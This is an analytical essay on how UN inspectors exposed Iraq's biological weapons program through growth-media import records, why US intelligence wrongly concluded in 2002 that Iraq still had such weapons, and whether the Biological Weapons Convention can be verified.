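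1. In 1988 TSMID imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media.
2. By Iraq's own account, all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the 1988 imports would have lasted about 195 years.
3. The manufacturers guaranteed the media for four to five years. In five years the hospitals could have used at most 1,000 kilograms.
4. About 38,000 of the 39,000 kilograms would therefore have passed the guarantee date unused.

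Iraq's figures for hospital use were vague and kept changing, but no likely error in them would have made its explanation plausible. To finish the imports within five years, the hospitals would have had to use 7,800 kilograms a year, 39 times as much as Iraq declared.

The packaging was also wrong for hospital use. Growth media spoil quickly once opened, so hospital laboratories normally get them in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram. TSMID imported its media in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. A single 100-kilogram drum held about half a year's supply for all of Iraq's hospitals combined.

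TSMID also ordered large amounts of only a few types of media, and these did not include the types hospitals use most. The media it ordered were suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism, both of which Iraq admitted studying for military purposes.

Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM learned of more purchases in 1989 and 1990 and found evidence in Iraq of further supplies in large packages. The Health Ministry meanwhile kept buying media in its usual small amounts. Only months after TSMID bought 2¼ tonnes of two types, the ministry ordered a few kilograms of the same ones, which it would hardly have needed if it had just received tonnes by mistake.

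Iraq might have done better to claim that the growth media were for industry, since factories can use tonnes of them. But it would then have had to show what the factories had made.

### The missing tonnes

UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes of the media imported in 1988 in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the records. By this account, the only hospitals to receive media were in regions that later had riots, and none were in the Baghdad region. Nobody had tried to resupply the hospitals, although Iraq still had tonnes of the same media in good condition. Iraq produced delivery documents to support its story, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

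Published totals for Iraq's imports of growth media differ. The Trench, summarising a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives 42 tonnes imported before 1991 and 20 missing. UNSCOM's April 1995 report gives 39 tonnes imported and 17 missing. Both say that inspectors found 22 tonnes. UNSCOM's figure covers only 1988, so the extra three tonnes were probably bought in 1989 and 1990. The 28 tonnes that UNSCOM had destroyed in 1996 are not comparable because they include chemical ingredients as well as growth media.

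### Machines, strains and interviews

TSMID's other purchases also suggested a weapons program. In 1989 it bought four filling machines. Such machines have many ordinary uses, but a weapons program needs them to put bacteria into munitions or containers. Iraq admitted the purchase only when UNSCOM confronted it with evidence. It said the machines were for a biopesticide project at Salman Pak, which it had never mentioned, and that bombing had destroyed them. It could not produce any scrap from the machines, and its account contradicted its earlier statement that it had moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing and lost none.

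TSMID bought a spray dryer that year, supposedly for the same project. According to the United Nations report of April 1995, the dryer could produce particles of a size suited to weapons but not to pesticides. TSMID had also tried to order dangerous strains of anthrax. Iraq denied this, but the supplier confirmed it.

After the autumn review, UNSCOM interviewed more than 50 Iraqis. From December 1994, its teams also audited the ten sites where Iraq's statements differed most from what earlier inspectors had found. According to The Trench, Nasir Hindawi, one of the program's leading scientists, told CNN in 2003 that he had orders to describe Al Hakam as entirely peaceful, but that "the inspectors were not fooled".

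### From denial to a partial confession

UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusions in February 1995. The United Nations report of October 1996 describes these as "unequivocal" conclusions that Iraq had produced biological weapons and had built Al Hakam to make the agents. In April 1995, UNSCOM wrote more cautiously of a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the items for weapons and used some of them to make agents. The 1996 report was written after Iraq confessed, so the April wording is probably a better guide to how sure UNSCOM was at the time.

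Iraq answered in March with a declaration much like its old one. UNSCOM considered the declaration so inaccurate that it did not try to verify it. In mid-May, according to the United Nations (1995), Iraqi officials agreed that there were significant questions about the biological program. Two weeks later they refused even to meet the biological experts who had come to Baghdad with UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus.

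The table shows how Iraq's account changed. The later entries come from FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*.

| Date | What Iraq declared |
|---|---|
| April 1991 | No biological weapons |
| August 1991 | Laboratory research at Salman Pak, with no bulk production |
| May 1992 | A very small defensive research program |
| March 1995 | Much the same: ten people, ten research papers and three types of bacteria |
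| 1 July 1995 | An offensive program that made two agents in bulk at Al Hakam, but no filled weapons |
| 4 August 1995 | The same account in writing |
| 17 August 1995 | 166 filled bombs, 25 filled missile warheads, and more agents and sites |
| November 1995 | A draft of a new full declaration, with serious gaps |
| June 1996 | A full declaration of 622 pages |
| September 1997 | Another full declaration, which outside experts could not verify |

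Iraq confessed in July partly because it wanted the oil embargo lifted. By late May, the biological program was the main subject it had disclosed almost nothing about. Tariq Aziz offered to address it if UNSCOM and the IAEA would declare the chemical, missile and nuclear files closed. Ekeus did not go that far, but he reported in June that most of the chemical and missile work was complete. Aziz told him on 30 June that the report was positive enough, and the next day Iraqi officials gave a short oral account of the offensive program.

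UNSCOM suspected that Iraq, in its written draft, had adjusted the amounts of agent produced and media consumed to explain the missing tonnes. The draft also left out anything showing that Iraq had filled weapons or that the military was involved.

### The general and the chicken farm

On 17 July Saddam Hussein threatened to end cooperation unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, the head of the weapons programs, left for Jordan. According to UNMOVIC, he had personally supervised the biological program and approved its funding.

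Within a week Iraq had invited Ekeus back and dropped the deadline. On 17 August Aziz told him that Kamel had hidden information from Iraq's leaders. This was false, since Aziz had sat on the committee that decided to deny the program. That evening Iraq withdrew the declaration it had made less than two weeks earlier and admitted to filling weapons just before the Gulf War. It said it had filled 166 bombs, a number it later lowered to 157. It also disclosed making toxins at the vaccine factory in Daura and at an agricultural research centre in Fudaliyah.

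Iraq had still not handed over any documents, and Ekeus complained publicly on 20 August, just before he was due to leave. An Iraqi general then asked him to stop at Kamel's farm on the way to the airfield. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus's team found the boxes that security officers had arranged to look like Kamel's private hoard. The boxes held more than half a million pages, along with videotapes, computer disks and weapons parts. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear program. Those on the biological program seemed to be only a fraction of what it must have produced, but UNMOVIC says one videotape from the farm showed Iraqi staff testing biological munitions.

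In May and June 1996 an UNSCOM team supervised the demolition of Al Hakam. Workers blew up the buildings and buried the remains. UNSCOM also had equipment from Daura and Fudaliyah brought there to be destroyed.

### Was it the records or the defector?

Iraq admitted its offensive program, its bulk production and Al Hakam's real purpose five weeks before Kamel defected. UNSCOM got these admissions by questioning Iraq about the import records, helped by Iraq's hope of ending the embargo. The story that Kamel's defection exposed the whole program is therefore wrong.

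The United Nations says that by 1995 the evidence suggested bulk production of biological agents "and, possibly, their weaponization", which means putting them into weapons. The filling machines had raised this suspicion, but Iraq continued to deny it until Kamel was in Jordan.

Iraq made its main disclosures and led UNSCOM to the boxes before Ekeus met Kamel, whom he saw only on the way home from Baghdad. Iraqi officials knew what Kamel could reveal and evidently wanted to disclose it first. UNSCOM reported only that Kamel gave it useful information.

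In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), issued that December, UNSCOM said that the new disclosures had confirmed what it already believed from its own work, but that it would otherwise have needed considerable time to establish the facts. UNSCOM had an interest in stressing its own success, but the July admission supports its claim about production. The defection may have mattered even more because it ended the ultimatum. Without the defection, Iraq might have stopped cooperating at the end of August, when UNSCOM knew only part of what Iraq had done.

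### What the imports could not show

The import records revealed the growth media but not most of the machines. Nine of the large vessels at Al Hakam came from a veterinary laboratory in Iraq, which had installed them in 1983 to make vaccine. A smaller fermenter came from Taji, and an Iraqi factory made the storage tanks. In 1988 Iraq agreed to buy a 5,000-litre fermenter abroad, but the supplier could not get an export licence. An investigator who looked only for suspicious equipment purchases would have missed most of the plant.

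The records also could not show how many weapons Iraq had made. UNSCOM could check Iraq's figures for growth media against those of foreign sellers, but it had no similar outside check on the weapons, which Iraq had secretly destroyed in 1991. The missing 17 tonnes of media proved that Iraq's story was false, but some of that media might have been wasted or might still have been hidden.

A former member of the program later told the Iraq Survey Group that staff had used about 550 kilograms of the "lost" media to grow anthrax that Iraq never declared. This is only one person's account, and the amount is about 3% of the missing 17 tonnes. UNSCOM never accounted for all of it. According to FAS, a panel of international experts examined Iraq's latest declaration in July 1998 and concluded that they could not verify it. Experts had found Iraq's declarations inadequate three times before.

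Iraq also made the investigation easier by buying so much growth media abroad through one office in a single year. A more careful government could have spread the orders over several years and buyers, or made the media itself. Taha told the Iraq Survey Group that during the 1990s her team had studied how to produce media in Iraq to get around sanctions, though the group found no direct evidence that Iraq used such media to grow anthrax after 1991. The Soviet Union had a large microbial industry, so a search of foreign sales records would probably have revealed much less about its program.

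## Why was Iraq believed to have weapons it no longer had?

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies reported with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, which sums up their joint view, and added that Iraq was making chemical weapons again, probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a 2005 report to President Bush on the failure, found that all these judgements were wrong. As far as anyone has since established, Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons by 1992.

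Before the Gulf War, the agencies had underestimated Iraq's weapons programs. They thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but Iraq later admitted to more than 30,000. They had also missed much of its nuclear program. The commission found that this humbling experience influenced the agencies' estimates for years.

### From missing records to hidden weapons

UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998 with a long list of items it called "unaccounted for." According to *Disarming Iraq* (Conetta 2003), the term covered cases where Iraq had no documents, where its documents disagreed, or where inspectors could not count the physical remains. For example, Iraq said it had melted down 15,900 empty munitions, but it could show only metal ingots. UNSCOM could not confirm this account, but it might still have been true.

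The CIA's public paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (October 2002) treated such gaps as evidence that the weapons existed. The table compares its claims with UNSCOM's doubts, as Conetta lists them.

| Item | What UNSCOM could not confirm | What the CIA inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Scud-type missiles | That Iraq had destroyed two of the 819 it imported and seven it had built | A hidden force of up to a few dozen |
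| Chemical bombs | That Iraq had dropped 6,526 of the bombs it said it had used against Iran | At least 6,000 bombs missing, which pointed to a stockpile |
| Shells filled with mustard agent | That Iraq had lost about 550 in the Gulf War | About 550 shells missing, which pointed to a stockpile |

(UNSCOM had called all 819 imported missiles accounted for in 1995, but its later figure was 817.)

The secret estimate of Iraq's chemical stocks grew in a similar way. In 1999 the agencies put them at 10 to 100 tonnes, largely because Iraq's accounts contained discrepancies. They also calculated that Iraq could make another 200 tonnes from ingredients it had not accounted for. In October 2002 they raised the estimate to between 100 and 500 tonnes.

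The main new evidence was a set of overhead pictures, taken from March 2002 onward, of trucks moving between ammunition depots. Some of the trucks were of a type that Iraq had used to carry chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts inferred that the trucks were carrying chemical munitions. They then took the number of trips to mean that Iraq had a large quantity of these munitions, and concluded from the quantity that it must be making new ones. The agencies also had some reports from informants, but rated none of them highly reliable.

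Conetta calls it a "fragile assumption" that Iraq could have produced complete and consistent records if it had wanted to. He points out that congressional auditors reported in 2002 that the Pentagon had lost track of 1.2 million protective suits. The comparison is only partly fair, because Iraq had lied about its weapons and deliberately kept no record of destroying them, so the gaps in its records deserved more suspicion. But inspectors could not tell from those gaps whether Iraq had any weapons left, or how many.

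Some agents also lose their strength in storage, especially if crudely made. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggests that intelligence agencies failed to track this decay and may have assumed Iraq's production would keep growing whatever inspectors did.

### Curveball

Until 2000 the agencies wrote that Iraq could have biological weapons. They began writing that it did have them mainly because of one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. He said that Iraq had built mobile germ factories to evade inspectors, that one had started production in 1997, and that he had been present when an accident killed 12 workers in 1998.

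Curveball's story was plausible. UNSCOM had found an Iraqi document about mobile fermenters, and an Iraqi scientist had told inspectors that the program was moving in that direction, according to the CIA. Curveball also gave detailed technical descriptions, and American contractors found that the design would work, though this showed only that he understood the engineering.

The DIA did not try to check whether Curveball was honest. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit" and that judging the reports was the analysts' job. The analysts could tell whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had been where he said. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, whereas British and American officials had questioned the Soviet defectors Pasechnik and Alibek in person for months.

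There were several warnings before the war:

- In May 2000 an American official met him. According to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, no other American saw him before the war. The official noticed that he seemed to have a hangover and that he spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none.
- In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that pictures of one site showed a wall across the route that his trucks supposedly took. Analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them.
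- In April 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it believed much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.
- In the autumn of 2002 a German official told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be making things up. He added that his service would deny this in public.

On 19 December 2002, CIA staff argued over whether to trust the informant. An officer from the division that dealt with the Germans said that nobody had vetted him and that he had become less helpful once he had permission to stay in Germany. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, accurate and supported by another source. The officer reasonably objected that the supporting evidence proved only that the informant had visited the places he described. The analyst seems to have won the argument, since the CIA kept using the reports.

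The agencies believed three other informants had confirmed the story, with one report each. One later took back his statement. Another had come through the Iraqi National Congress, a group of exiles opposed to Saddam. The DIA labelled him a fabricator in May 2002 but never withdrew his report, and analysts began using it again two months later. In the October estimate, the agencies attributed the claim about mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources", so readers could not tell how much of it came from Curveball.

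On 27 January 2003, the CIA's office in Germany warned headquarters that the Germans could not verify what Curveball said. The next day, President Bush repeated the claim about mobile plants in his State of the Union address. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, spent several days with his staff removing doubtful material from the speech in which he would present the American case to the UN Security Council. The division chief says that he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and then its director, George Tenet, by telephone on the night before Powell's speech. McLaughlin does not remember a warning, and Tenet says that they did not discuss Curveball. The commission could not fully settle who was right, but it found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts. On 5 February, he presented the claim about mobile laboratories to the Security Council.

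After the invasion, investigators learned that Curveball's employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the project began. Travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. The people he had named as designers of the mobile plants had never heard of him. When the CIA first questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, and the agency withdrew his reports that May. It suspected he had lied to gain asylum, and found no sign that the exiles had coached him.

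### What UNMOVIC found

UNMOVIC began inspections on 27 November 2002, after almost four years without UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. In December Iraq submitted a new declaration and maintained that it had done no banned work in those years. Neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA found a stockpile. According to Conetta, UNMOVIC supervised the destruction of about 65 Al-Samoud missiles, which could fly farther than the UN allowed, and took possession of a few empty chemical projectiles. The IAEA made more than 200 inspections at 150 places and found no substantiated evidence of a revived nuclear program.

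UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) sorts about 100 open questions into 29 groups and suggests what Iraq could do to settle each one. UNMOVIC said it called an issue unresolved when it lacked convincing evidence or, in a few cases, when evidence conflicted with Iraq's account. It admitted that it was often hard to list every way Iraq could settle an issue. An honest Iraqi official would therefore have had trouble knowing what would be enough, especially for the years after 1998, for which Iraq had to support a claim that it had done nothing.

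Finding no weapons also did not prove that Iraq had none. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote that inspectors could never be certain they had seen everything, and argued that this was a reason to keep them in Iraq. Conetta agrees, because inspectors and surveillance flights would at least have given early warning of any new program. The invasion ended the inspections later that month.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

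The Iraq Survey Group had ample money from the DIA and drew on experts from American agencies, Australia and Britain, according to a declassified article from the CIA. Those three governments had gone to war over the weapons and had every reason to hope that the group would find them, which makes its negative findings more believable. It published them in 2004. Its volume on germ weapons, *Biological Warfare*, gives these main conclusions:

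- Iraq appears to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and probably its bulk agent too.
- There was no direct evidence that after 1996 it had plans for a new program or did biological work for military purposes.
- There was no evidence of mobile germ factories. American forces had captured two suspicious trailers, and Curveball had said that parts of them looked like the equipment he described. The group concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen.
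- Iraq could have restarted a basic program within weeks or months of deciding to, but the group found no sign of such a decision.

The Iraq Survey Group could not settle some questions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of its 157 biological bombs, so the remains of up to 25 might lie undiscovered. Any bomb that escaped destruction would probably hold only degraded agent. Rihab Taha, who had run Al Hakam, said she kept starter cultures of weapons microbes until early 1992 and then destroyed them, but the group could not verify this. Another official kept some starter cultures until 2003. The group reached no firm conclusion on whether Iraq had worked on ricin, a plant poison, after the Gulf War. It thought Iraq had intended to develop smallpox as a weapon, but found no conclusive evidence that Iraq ever had the virus.

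The group also discovered that Iraqi intelligence had run undeclared laboratories in the Baghdad area that UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had never heard of. Scientists working for the service developed poisons for assassinations and, until the mid-1990s, tested them on people, who died. The group found no link to military weapons but could not establish everything the laboratories had done. An employee at one laboratory said it was emptied of equipment and documents in December 2002, just after UNMOVIC's inspections had begun. Iraq was therefore still hiding things from inspectors shortly before the war, even though it no longer had an arsenal.

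### Why would a disarmed government obstruct inspectors?

Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq's position as a "cheater's dilemma". Because Iraq had lied, each new admission proved its earlier declarations false and made an end to the sanctions less likely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. The American reaction to Iraq's 1995 confession supports this. American agencies concluded that they had badly underestimated the old program, and in 1997 they judged that Iraq was still hiding parts of it.

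Subordinates who had lied faced the same dilemma and could not easily prove that they had now handed over everything. The Iraq Survey Group found, for example, that staff at Al Hakam had concealed how they moved and destroyed bulk agent in 1991, and that Iraq was still giving the UN a false account in 2003. The staff told the truth only several months after the invasion. Braut-Hegghammer, in a talk at Oxford based on Iraqi records, described how officials disagreed about what to disclose and what to deny.

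*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025), gives Iraq's doubt that the sanctions would ever end as its main explanation. That doubt made the dilemma worse, because Iraq had much less reason to confess if it expected nothing in return. But the dilemma does not explain why Iraq lied in April 1991, before anyone had caught it cheating.

Another explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. According to a CBS News account of what he told his American captors, he kept his disarmament secret from the Iranians but expected the CIA to be good enough to discover it, after which the United States would lift the sanctions and he could rearm. His fear of Iran was real, since the two countries had fought for eight years and a senior general had told UNSCOM that Iraq was always worried about an Iranian attack.

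The CBS News account treats Saddam's explanation as sincere because he expected to be executed and wanted his story told. But the explanation also makes him look cunning, which he may have wanted too. His plan required the CIA to see through a deception that would still fool Iran. Iraq had also told the UN for years that it had no such weapons, which fits poorly with trying to frighten Iran. Fear of Iran may explain why Saddam tolerated some doubt about his weapons, but it is a less convincing reason for a decade of obstruction.

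Pride probably played some part. The CIA's 2006 review of its own mistakes, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can lessons from Iraq be applied to US-Iran tensions?*, describes how matters looked "through an Iraqi prism", starting with Iraq's reputation and security. Saddam may have found it humiliating to let foreigners search his palaces or to admit that he had given in. This could explain some of the quarrels over access, but not the missing records. His wish to protect his security services explains those quarrels at least as well.

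### How analysts read the signs

In its 2006 review, the CIA concluded that its analysts had not spent enough time considering whether Iraq had changed. It found that by the end of 1995 Iraq's statements were "for the most part, accurate" (quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012)). Iraq had a habit of lying until it was caught and then giving way, which the CIA called "cheat and retreat". When Iraq later made "clumsy but genuine" moves towards openness, analysts saw the same pattern. According to the passages in Time, these moves even seemed to confirm that Iraq could hide evidence.

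The WMD Commission reached a similar view. It thought analysts' initial suspicion of Iraq was reasonable, and noted that other major intelligence services shared it. But the suspicion hardened until analysts wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. When Iraq tried to buy aluminium tubes, most agencies decided they were for enriching uranium. Iraq said, correctly, that they were for rockets. Analysts called this a cover story, although the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996.

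The role of politics is less clear. The commission found no evidence that anyone had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, and the analysts all denied it. But the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* compares drafts of the CIA's public paper and finds that every change made the charges stronger. The CIA had a draft by July 2002, three months before the secret estimate that the paper supposedly summarised. In that estimate, the agencies wrote that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, but the public paper repeats their figure of 100 to 500 tonnes without this caveat. Analysts may have sincerely believed that Iraq had the weapons, while officials expressed less doubt to the public than the analysts had.

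### How much does obstruction prove?

A short calculation with invented numbers shows why the reasons for Iraq's behaviour matter. Imagine 200 countries in Iraq's position, of which 100 have hidden weapons and 100 have none. Suppose 90% of the armed countries obstruct inspectors. How strongly obstruction suggests hidden weapons then depends on how often the disarmed countries obstruct them too.

| | If 80% of disarmed countries obstruct | If 10% of disarmed countries obstruct |
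|---|---|---|
| Armed countries that obstruct | 90 | 90 |
| Disarmed countries that obstruct | 80 | 10 |
| Chance that an obstructing country is armed | 90 out of 170, or about 53% | 90 out of 100, or 90% |

A locked gate is strong evidence of weapons if disarmed countries rarely obstruct inspectors, but if they nearly always do, it raises the chance of weapons only from 50% to 53%. An analyst who asks only how an armed Iraq would behave cannot tell these cases apart, because the chance that an armed Iraq would obstruct is 90% in both.

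Nobody knows how likely a disarmed Iraq was to obstruct inspectors, but the chance was probably much closer to 80% than to 10%. Even without weapons, Iraq had many reasons to obstruct, including old lies, frightened officials, Iran, pride, and Saddam's fear of a coup. Analysts did not have to decide which mattered most, because each made obstruction more likely. Repeated obstruction would also have added little evidence that Iraq had weapons, if Iraq blocked the inspectors for the same reason each time.

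The example can also include searches that find nothing. Suppose that disarmed countries obstruct 80% of the time, and that inspectors would find hidden weapons in 30% of the countries that have them. They would catch 27 of the 90 armed countries that obstruct, leaving 63 armed countries and 80 disarmed ones. The chance that any given one of these countries has weapons falls from 53% to 44%. If the weapons were hidden too well for any search to find, the chance would stay at 53%, and an empty search could never raise it. Yet in a memorandum for a senior policymaker about the mobile factories, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden."

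Obstruction was still a breach of Iraq's obligations and a good reason to keep looking. But analysts seeking evidence of an actual program needed to find something that a disarmed country would be unlikely to do. UNSCOM had found such evidence in 1994 and 1995, when it learned that Iraq had bought more growth media than its hospitals could use.

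## Can a ban on biological weapons be verified at all?

Western governments underestimated Iraq's biological weapons before 1991, and in 2002 they believed Iraq had weapons that no longer existed. The far larger Soviet program violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about seventeen years. Since 1991 governments have argued over whether the treaty should have its own inspectors, and both sides can find support in these two cases.

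Some of the disagreement is about what "verify" means. In the strict sense, inspectors verify a ban by showing that a state has no weapons program, which UNSCOM and UNMOVIC never managed in Iraq despite years of access. In a looser sense, they verify it by making it likely enough that they would catch a large program. A verification system that fails the strict test could still be worth having.

### Twenty-one measures

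The parties to the BWC hold a review conference about every five years. At the 1991 conference, soon after the Gulf War, they asked a group of government experts, which became known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes the group's work and the negotiations that followed. Borrie and Lennane took part in those negotiations as diplomats.

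VEREX reported in September 1993 on 21 measures. Governments could apply some from a distance, such as by studying satellite photographs, tracking exports or reading scientific publications. Others required people on site to interview staff, take samples, audit records or watch a plant continuously. VEREX concluded that combinations of these measures would strengthen the treaty. It also acknowledged that the measures had technical shortcomings, partly because some of the equipment was still in development or not on sale.

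The Iraqi plant Al Hakam shows why combining verification measures matters. Visits and cameras could not prove what the plant was for. UNSCOM exposed Iraq's lie about it by comparing foreign sales records for growth media with Iraq's own figure for hospital use, neither of which proved much alone. This happened about a year after VEREX reported, so the VEREX experts reached their conclusion about combining measures without the best example of it.

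Adding verification measures helps less when one cover story can explain everything they find. The Soviet claim to be doing secret defensive work explained the guards, the dangerous microbes and the sealed laboratories. A combination of measures works best if at least one uses evidence that the suspected government doesn't control, such as another country's export records.

### A draft full of brackets

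In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States, as the treaty's depositaries, called a special conference to consider the VEREX report. (Russia's Defence Ministry was meanwhile keeping American and British visitors out of its laboratories.) The conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol to the treaty. The protocol was to cover definitions, better yearly reports, measures to check compliance, and cooperation on peaceful biology, which many developing countries wanted.

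The checks on compliance were of three kinds:

- Each state would regularly declare its most relevant sites and activities, such as defence programs and vaccine plants, even if they were entirely peaceful.
- Inspectors would visit some of the declared sites as a matter of routine, to see whether the declarations were accurate. A state could also invite a visit to clear up a question.
- If one state accused another, inspectors could investigate a suspect site or an alleged attack.

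The Ad Hoc Group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001. From 1997, delegates worked on a draft that marked disputed wording with square brackets. In the March 1998 text, even the heading "Voluntary Visits" was in brackets (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1998). The last available version contains more than 1,200 pairs of brackets, and delegations still disagreed on investigations, compliance measures and cooperation.

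In 2001 the group's chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed a compromise text. In May, China, Cuba, Iran and four other states said they wanted to keep negotiating from the old draft. On 25 July the United States rejected the compromise. The group worked by consensus, which gave every state a veto, so the negotiations collapsed. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), a number of delegates had wanted to continue without the United States.

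### The American objections

The United States said the protocol would be ineffective. It also wanted to protect secret information about its work on defending people against germ attack, and American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspections would expose their trade secrets. Revill and colleagues write that other major powers shared these concerns to some extent. Most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification" and spoke instead of "enhancing confidence" in compliance.

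The Soviet case makes the objection about effectiveness easy to understand. A cheating government could leave its secret site out of its declaration, or declare it as a vaccine plant and clean it before visitors came. If the visitors then found nothing, other governments might trust the cheating government more than before.

One reply is that inspections can deter a government without being sure to catch it. Suppose inspections have a 10% chance each year of exposing a hidden program. A government might accept that risk for one year, but over seventeen years the chance of exposure would rise to about 83% if each year's chance were independent. The real risk would grow more slowly, because a cover story that worked one year will probably work the next.

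Inspections deter a government only if it believes both that inspectors may catch it and that other governments will then act. Britain and the United States learned the main Soviet secret in 1989 and raised it privately for more than two years, while Biopreparat went on developing weapons. Iraq lied in April 1991 although it faced the most intrusive inspections ever arranged. Its leaders apparently expected the inspections to be short and the inspectors easy to fool.

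Routine declarations are the better reply to the American objection. A government that has to describe its sites in detail every year commits itself before it knows what others have found out. It must then keep its later statements consistent with the earlier ones, as Iraq failed to do. Declarations would also make it a violation to hide a plant. Under the BWC as it stands, a state may lawfully own a vaccine plant that nobody has heard of. If a protocol required the state to declare such plants, inspectors who found a hidden one would not have to prove what its owner intended, an advantage nuclear inspectors already have.

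The companies' fears were harder to answer politically. The chemical industry had accepted inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector in Iraq, thinks it did so partly out of "historical guilt" about its role in chemical weapons. Drug companies felt no such guilt and never accepted intrusive inspections, he said in an interview that Revill and colleagues quote. The Russian visit to Pfizer had also alarmed them.

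Biodefence is the most difficult of the three subjects. An army has good reason to hide which diseases it cannot protect its soldiers against. But the second Soviet cover story was that the secret work was defensive, so a protocol that exempted biodefence would have given cheats an easy way to hide weapons work.

The objections that the protocol was too weak to catch cheats and too intrusive for companies could both be true, because inspectors might learn an honest company's secrets and still miss a weapons program that a government had hidden before they arrived. The problem with the American position is that the alternative was no inspections at all. Governments still had to rely on defectors and their own intelligence services, and those services were badly wrong about Iraq the following year.

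### Two cases, opposite lessons

Much of the Soviet and Iraqi evidence can support either side.

| Evidence | For a sceptic | For a supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet yearly reports in the late 1980s | A state that breaks the treaty will also lie in its declarations | Nobody had the right to check the reports |
| Visits to Soviet and Russian sites, 1991–94 | Hosts who had time to prepare kept visitors from finding proof | Visitors still saw equipment that the hosts could not explain |
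| Iraq's growth media | UNSCOM took three years and needed other governments' help | UNSCOM broke Iraq's story before Kamel defected |
| Iraq after 1998 | Seven years of inspections had not settled what was left | Intelligence agencies made their worst errors while no inspectors were there |

Supporters of a protocol should be careful about citing UNSCOM's successes in Iraq. UNSCOM worked in a defeated country under sanctions and the threat of air strikes. Inspectors under an ordinary treaty would have fewer rights and much less help if a government refused them entry. UNSCOM's success at Al Hakam therefore doesn't show that inspectors under the protocol would have exposed the plant. Before the Gulf War, they would have had no right to visit it, because Iraq had not ratified the BWC.

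Iraq is also an imperfect example for sceptics of verification, because UNSCOM had to reconstruct a program after Iraq had destroyed the weapons, burned papers and rehearsed its witnesses. If inspectors had been receiving declarations since the early 1980s, they could have compared Iraq's later claims with older records, and some of the questions that UNSCOM could not answer in 1998 would not have arisen.

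The Soviet case is closer to what a treaty's inspectors would face, since the Soviet Union was a powerful state that nobody could force to open its laboratories. It also made many of its own supplies, so trade records would have revealed less. A protocol would have given other states a legal right to ask for access to military sites, but the Defence Ministry might well have refused anyway. Refusing would have clearly breached a treaty, but other governments would still have had to decide how to respond.

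On balance, the two cases suggest that a ban can be verified in the looser sense. Inspectors made it harder for both governments to keep lying, and they are most likely to detect programs that need factories and thousands of staff. They cannot certify that a country has no program, and they could miss a small one entirely. The protocol probably would have been worth having, provided that governments did not treat an inspection that found nothing as proof of compliance.

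### Verification returns to the agenda

Discussion of verification was largely stagnant after 2001, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In 2022, the Ninth Review Conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group had sixty working days over four years to cover seven topics, one of them compliance and verification. Its instructions, quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), were to develop specific measures, "including possible legally-binding measures". The group also needs consensus, and the treaty had 189 parties by May 2025, according to CBW Events (2025).

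Revill and colleagues had published their own suggestions for the 2022 conference. They wanted a new version of VEREX to examine methods that had improved since 1993, such as tracing a microbe's origin from its genes and searching public data. They also wanted clear procedures for raising and investigating a suspicion, because good technology is of little use if states have not agreed when to use it. Finally, they wanted more staff for the treaty's support unit, which had three people. They admitted that these proposals were less ambitious than the protocol of the 1990s, but thought them more realistic.

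### The AI proposal of September 2025

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC. He promised an AI verification system "that everyone can trust." This was a surprise, because the United States had resisted verification of the treaty since 2001. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no policy paper followed.

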